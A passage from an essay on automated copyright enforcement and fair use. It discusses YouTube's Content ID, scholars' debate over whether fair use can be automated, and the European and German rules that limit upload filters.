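Sag also cites a study by Jennifer Urban and colleagues, which found that 4.2 percent of sampled takedown notices were fundamentally flawed and another 28.4 percent were of questionable validity. These percentages combine many kinds of defect, and they do not measure Content ID's error rate, because takedown notices include a legal declaration and Content ID claims do not.

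### Editing for the filter

Burk uses *Every Frame a Painting*, a series of video essays about how films work, as an example of a creator adapting to automated enforcement. Tony Zhou, one of its makers, wrote in 2017 that a video could meet the criteria for fair use and still be taken down, so he learned to edit his "way around that system". He spent about a week privately uploading test clips to see which ones YouTube flagged. The results shaped how long the series' clips were, which studios' films it used, how it combined narration with film sound, and its pace. Zhou also reordered shots and flipped them left to right.

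None of this had much to do with the law. Flipping a shot or picking a film because its studio's claims are easier to avoid doesn't make criticism fairer. Viewers who took the series as a model for lawful film criticism would have unknowingly learned how to get past Content ID instead. Zhou, though, knew the difference. His practice had changed but his understanding of fair use had not, and both would have to change for Burk's prediction to hold.

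Kaye and Gray's study helps to separate creators' views of copyright law from their views of YouTube's enforcement. They analyzed 144 English-language videos from 2017 to 2019 in which creators talked about copyright on YouTube, and sorted the content into opinions, theories about how enforcement worked, and strategies for avoiding claims. In 115 of the videos, the creator expressed no feeling for or against copyright law in general, and the other 29 were almost evenly split. Creators expressed a view of YouTube's enforcement in 83 videos, and in 75 of those the view was negative.

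The researchers found the videos by searching for terms such as "copyright strike", which would turn up people with a grievance, so the proportions don't describe creators as a whole. Still, many of these creators blamed YouTube without blaming copyright law, which suggests they hadn't confused the two. The study didn't cover people who never make a video about copyright, and they may be more likely to confuse them.

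The evidence that creators change their practice is more consistent. YouTubers interviewed for *Decolonial Discourse in Postcolonial Contexts* (2026) used shared ideas about enforcement to reduce the chance of copyright claims, and emphasized their own opinions and reactions in their videos. One participant in India thought Facebook was "much more easygoing" about copyright. Adding commentary may well strengthen a fair use argument, so adapting to a filter can sometimes bring a video closer to what the law allows.

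YouTube has also made it easier to give in to a copyright claim. *YouTube gives creators 4 AI tracks to clear music copyright claims* (Rijo, 2026) reports that creators outside the European Economic Area can now replace a claimed song with an AI-generated instrumental. This helps someone who wanted background music, but not a critic discussing the song, because replacing it would remove the subject of the video.

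### Have courts adopted the filter's limits?

Sag's article is mainly a legal argument that private enforcement has displaced copyright law online. Television networks' lawyers followed the courts, so a new ruling could change what viewers saw. After the *Campbell* decision on parody, for example, networks felt safer using other people's footage in programs such as *The Daily Show*. By contrast, a landmark fair use decision would not change Content ID's matches unless YouTube or the rightsholders changed their settings.

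Platforms also decide how much opportunity users have to contest a removal. A private filtering agreement can leave out the DMCA's procedure for objecting. In 2014 the music site SoundCloud let the major record labels remove any upload without consultation or review.

Citing Sag, Burk went further and suggested that formal copyright law "may be incorporating" what people have come to expect from automatic removal. But Sag describes courts and statutes losing influence over what happens online, which is different from judges changing the meaning of fair use to match a filter. Neither Burk nor Sag identifies a court that has done so. The closest example in Burk's essay is the withdrawn passage on algorithms in *Lenz*, but the court did not propose there that a filter's threshold be treated as the legal limit.

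It is also unclear which way the public's expectations are moving. Sag mentioned a theory by law professor Jim Gibson that cautious publishers and broadcasters gradually shrink the space for unlicensed copying by paying for permission they may not need. Sag thought the internet was having the opposite effect. People see fan fiction, remixes and home movies set to popular songs everywhere, and may conclude that all of it is allowed. He called for research to find out whether they do.

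What people see online depends heavily on what rightsholders choose to tolerate. Gray and Suzor's 2020 study of 76.7 million YouTube videos, which Kaye and Gray summarize, examined how often different kinds of video were removed. YouTube was very effective at removing obvious piracy, such as whole films and live sports broadcasts. Some videos of people playing and commenting on computer games may technically infringe, but such videos were rarely removed for copyright reasons because they are good publicity for the games. Removal rates alone cannot show which of these videos a court would have found fair.

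Since rightsholders mostly choose advertising over blocking, people may be learning from Content ID that they can use what they like as long as the owner gets the money. That rule gives someone who uploads a whole song more freedom than the law does, but it denies critics income they are entitled to keep when their use of a clip is fair. Courts might also adopt the rule, because a rightsholder could argue that unpaid clips harm an established market for advertising revenue, which would bear on the fourth fair use factor. A year's claims led to at most 106 lawsuits, so judges would have few chances to rule on that argument.

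## Is imperfect automated fair use better than none?

Burk's essay ends with two possible futures, both bad for fair use. If filters continue to leave fair use out, as Content ID does, it will survive only for the few people who can afford to litigate until a court rules for them. If programmers build an approximation into the filters, the public will get a much cruder test than the legal one and come to accept it as the law. Burk recommends neither, and suggests that the goals of copyright may need rethinking altogether.

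Burk had once been more willing to compromise. The essay cites the built-in defaults in Burk's 2001 plan with Cohen as an example of the theory that occasional, biased access is better than none. Burk had since grown "increasingly chary" of such schemes, and cited the history of the 1976 classroom guidelines as the reason. That can't be the whole explanation, because the 2001 paper had already warned about the guidelines. The setting had also changed, since platform filters lack anything like the 2001 plan's legal guarantee and public key holder. Users could therefore easily mistake the program's limit for the legal one.

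### Flexible but out of reach

Law professor Christopher Sprigman reviewed a draft of the essay in January 2018 for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, and was not sure that Burk was right. Sprigman called current fair use "flexible, but inaccessible", since a user needs a motive and the money to go through a federal lawsuit. Automation would probably turn fair use into a more elaborate version of fair dealing. But cheap rules that everyone can use are not necessarily worse than a generous standard that hardly anyone can use. Sprigman thought the answer depended partly on whether the people writing the rules would listen to users as well as owners, and whether they would have to revisit the rules regularly to add exceptions and remove bad ones.

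This is a strong reply because it compares a crude check with what most uploaders would realistically get otherwise, which is no check at all. Burk mostly compared automated fair use with a court applying the four factors, but almost no uploader ever reaches court.

Elkin-Koren had already made a similar case in 2017. Copyrighted material used to stay online unless someone showed that it infringed, whereas material that a program detects now comes down unless the owner has authorized it. Elkin-Koren cites a study in which 7.3 percent of takedown requests raised a possible fair use defense. Having people check every request for such defenses would make the takedown procedure impractical, so automating fair use is the only workable answer to automated removal.

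In this proposal, a program would screen everything and people would review the inconclusive cases. Courts would judge the program instead of each removal, deciding how often it could disagree with judges and how low its estimated probability of fair use must be before a rightsholder could send a takedown notice. A rightsholder clearly shouldn't send one if the probability is close to 100 percent and may send one if it is zero, but Elkin-Koren leaves open what should happen at 34 or 69 percent.

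Rightsholders would gain a good deal of certainty from this, because they could rely on an approved program even if a court later found the use fair. The benefit to uploaders would depend on where the courts set the cutoff score. A court that approved a cutoff would also give official weight to a program's version of fair use, which is the last stage of the process Burk feared.

Yu would start with the clear cases. Programs would first allow the uses they can recognize, courts would handle the rest, and the programs' share would grow as the technology improved. Yu also points out that software can deal with volumes no human staff could manage, and that its answers would cost users very little. In Lawrence Lessig's description, which Yu quotes, American fair use is "the right to hire a lawyer to defend your right to create". Yu sketches how a video platform might act on a program's estimate:

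- **Above 75 percent probability of fair use:** the video goes up.
- **Between 50 and 75 percent:** the video goes up, but the revenue goes into escrow for six months or a year.
- **Below 50 percent:** the video stays off the platform.

These decisions would be provisional. If a court later found that the use infringed, the rightsholder would get the money in escrow. This is a sensible way to handle doubtful cases, but the lower cutoff is harsh. Even if the estimates were perfectly calibrated, the platform would block every video that scored 45 percent, although 45 of every 100 would be lawful.

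Yu (2020) answered Burk directly in a longer article from the same year, *Artificial Intelligence, the Law-Machine Interface, and Fair Use Automation*. Yu agreed that automated fair use would change what creators make, but thought that any decision-making system does this. Court rulings on sampling, for instance, changed how musicians work. Yu thought the important question was whether machines would make "worse decisions, or make worse decisions more frequently" than people do. Cautious creators who now give up lawful uses might gain a lot from a quick answer, but Yu conceded that there was too little evidence to tell whether automation would help creators more than it hurt them.

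Yu is right that a change in behavior is not an objection by itself. But a court publishes its reasons, and musicians who think a sampling decision is wrong can say why, support an appeal or lobby for a new law. Even Sprigman, who was less worried than Burk, noted that it is easier to contest accessible legal reasoning than the output of a secret program.

### Who would build it, and who would check it?

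The 7.3 percent figure allows a rough comparison between a bad check and none. Suppose rightsholders ask for the removal of 10,000 videos, 730 of which are fair use, and a program classifies both fair and infringing videos correctly 90 percent of the time. These assumptions are generous, since some of the possible defenses in the study would have failed in court and nobody has shown that a program can reach 90 percent accuracy.

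| | 730 lawful videos | 9,270 infringing videos |
|---|---|---|
| No fair use check | All come down | All come down |
| Check that is 90 percent accurate | 657 stay up, 73 come down | 927 stay up, 8,343 come down |

Uploaders are much better off with the check. But 927 of the 1,584 videos it leaves up are infringing, so a rightsholder who controlled the program would want to make it stricter, which would block more lawful videos too. This is why it matters who builds the system. Burk expected rightsholders or platforms to build it, because they have the money and the motive, and thought users were unlikely to have any part in the design.

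Burk also doubted that human review would protect the public. To find the 73 lawful videos that the program rejected, someone would have to look through all 8,416 removals. Checking for both kinds of error would mean reviewing every decision, which would cancel the savings from automation. Burk's conclusion is a little too strong, since reviewers could estimate the error rate from a random sample and examine the removals that uploaders dispute. However, sampling would leave most mistakes uncorrected, and few uploaders dispute removals.

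Burk sees three obstacles to outside audits. Companies keep their programs secret, most judges and users couldn't understand the code if they saw it, and even experts often can't tell what a machine learning system has learned. His example is Google's image software, which labeled pictures of Black people as gorillas. Google's engineers couldn't find the cause, so they stopped the software from using the label for any picture.

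The gorilla case suggests that audits are more promising than Burk allows, because people discovered the fault from the output without seeing the code. Auditors could likewise test a fair use program on cases that courts had already decided. Repairing a fault may be harder, as the gorilla case also suggests. If engineers couldn't work out why a program kept rejecting parodies, they might have to choose between letting every supposed parody through and sending them all to human reviewers.

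Burk's prediction that users would not build such systems has held up less well. Ho and colleagues designed their 2025 prototype for creators, and language models have made similar tools much cheaper to build. Elkin-Koren also suggested that universities could use fair use software to manage the large collections of readings they post online for students. But a creator's own program can only give advice, because the platform still decides whether the video stays up and may use a different program.

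### A public algorithm to challenge the platform's

Elkin-Koren later gave more attention to who controls the software. *Contesting algorithms* (Elkin-Koren, 2020) observes that removal systems often serve a single goal, such as catching infringement, and neglect others, such as fair use. It proposes a public AI system that would challenge the platform's decisions to protect the neglected goals. The public system would deliberately slow down removals, and people could see from the disagreements between the two systems what choices the platform had made.

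Elkin-Koren and Perel (2023), in *Speech Contestation by Design*, explain why an outside challenger might be necessary. YouTube decides how similar a video must be to count as a match, applies that test to each upload and enforces the result, so it acts as legislature, judge and police. Its "Checks" tool also lets creators screen a video for copyrighted material before they publish it. This is close to the quick, cheap answer that Yu wants creators to have, but the tool looks for matches without considering fair use. A creator who responds by cutting a lawful clip never receives a claim, so the lost use doesn't appear in any statistics.

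A public system would answer some of Burk's institutional objections. Neither rightsholders nor platforms would control it, and comparing its results with those of YouTube's system would reveal patterns of error without requiring YouTube to disclose its code. The public system would also direct human reviewers to the most doubtful removals.

The workload could still be enormous. If the two systems disagreed about only 1 percent of the 2.5 billion Content ID claims in 2025, people would have 25 million cases to resolve, about twice the number that uploaders disputed. The public system would also have to learn from the same few hundred court opinions as a private one, so both might make the same mistakes and agree with each other. And a public system would not address Burk's main worry, that automated errors will change what fair use means. People would have more reason to accept its answers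 as the law than YouTube's, so its errors might change that meaning more.

### Europe's limits on filters

The European Union has instead tried restricting what filters may block. Article 17 of its 2019 Copyright Directive covers services, such as YouTube, that store large numbers of users' uploads and organize and promote them for profit. A service is liable for infringing uploads unless it has tried to get a license, acts quickly on complaints and, as Yu notes, makes "best efforts to ensure the unavailability of specific works" that rightsholders have identified. But these efforts must not keep lawful uploads off the service. Users can rely on exceptions for quotation, criticism, review, caricature, parody and pastiche, and can have a person review a decision to block their work.

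Poland asked the EU Court of Justice to annul the filtering duty, arguing that it threatened free expression. In *Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022), the Court accepted that platforms with many uploads could comply only by using automatic filters, and that this restricted expression. It upheld the duty because of its safeguards. A filter that cannot adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful uploads would violate freedom of expression, and a platform does not have to block an upload if it would need to make an independent legal assessment to decide whether the upload infringes. The Court did not set an acceptable error rate, so it is unclear whether a filter that blocks one in a hundred lawful uploads would be allowed.

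Germany had already put numbers on the idea in a law that took effect in August 2021. It presumes that an upload is lawful if it combines someone else's work with other content, contains less than half of that work, earns little or no money, and takes no more than:

- 15 seconds of a film or video;
- 15 seconds of a soundtrack;
- 160 characters of text;
- 125 kilobytes of a photograph or graphic.

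A platform may not automatically block an upload that meets these conditions. It must tell the rightsholder, who can complain, and it generally has to leave the material up until someone decides the complaint. These thresholds resemble the 1976 guidelines, but they only limit automatic blocking, so a shorter excerpt can still infringe and a longer one can be lawful.

The limits are also too low to help in most of the American disputes over fair use. William Fisher's copyright lecture played about 45 seconds of one recording, and Lessig's longest clip ran for 47 seconds. *The Nation* quoted at least 300 words from Ford's memoirs, but the limit of 160 characters allows only about one long sentence. A critic who makes a living from videos would not qualify even with a ten-second clip.

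German law lets uploaders flag material outside the thresholds as legally permitted, for example as a parody. If the flagged upload contains less than half of someone else's work and combines it with something else, the platform generally has to leave it up until an impartial person has decided any complaint from the rightsholder. Users who repeatedly flag material falsely lose this option for a time.

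The flag is more important than the numbers because it offers a way out of Burk's dilemma. The uploader, not a program, first judges whether a video is a parody, and a person reviews that judgment if the owner objects. This is close to what Burk and Cohen wanted in 2001. An exception can therefore have some effect in an automated system without being automated itself. Burk could reply that uploaders may learn to stop at 15 seconds, as teachers learned to stay within the classroom guidelines.

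It is hard to say how well the German rules work. Worldwide Content ID totals cannot show how many uploads the thresholds kept online, how often uploaders used the flag, or how often reviewers agreed with them. The European Commission's review of the Directive, due no earlier than June 2026, would be a good opportunity to collect these figures.

### Two seconds of Kraftwerk

Even an exception on a fixed list can be hard to apply. In 1997 the producers of Sabrina Setlur's song "Nur mir", including Moses Pelham, copied two seconds of rhythm from a 1977 Kraftwerk track and looped it under the song. Kraftwerk began legal action in 1999. Klassen-Rock (2026) recounts in *Metall auf Metall* that the case went to Germany's Federal Court of Justice five times and to the EU Court of Justice twice.

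In its first ruling, in 2019, the EU court held that member states could not add their own exceptions to the EU's list, so Germany could not rely on its broader "free use" rule. Germany then introduced an exception for pastiche, which was on the list. The EU court ruled on the meaning of pastiche in 2026. *Caricature, parodie, pastiche* (Wery, 2026) analyzes how it differs from parody and caricature. On September 3, 2026, the German court accepted the sample as pastiche. *BGH erlaubt Kraftwerk-Sampling als Pastiche seit 7. Juni 2021* (Hayes, 2026) reports that this applies only from June 7, 2021, so Kraftwerk won part of its case.

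The 15-second threshold would not have settled this dispute, because "Nur mir" was a commercial recording. A program would also have needed a rule for whether a two-second loop that runs through a song counts as two seconds or as several minutes. Comparing the two recordings could not have shown that the same sample became lawful on a particular day.

Fair use would be harder for a filter to apply than Europe's exceptions, because fair use has no fixed list of purposes. A filter that reliably left up quotations and parodies in Europe might still fail in the United States. Germany's flagging system would transfer more easily, since an uploader can flag a video as fair use just as easily as parody. But YouTube runs Content ID voluntarily, and American law does not require it to leave a disputed video up while a person reviews the claim.
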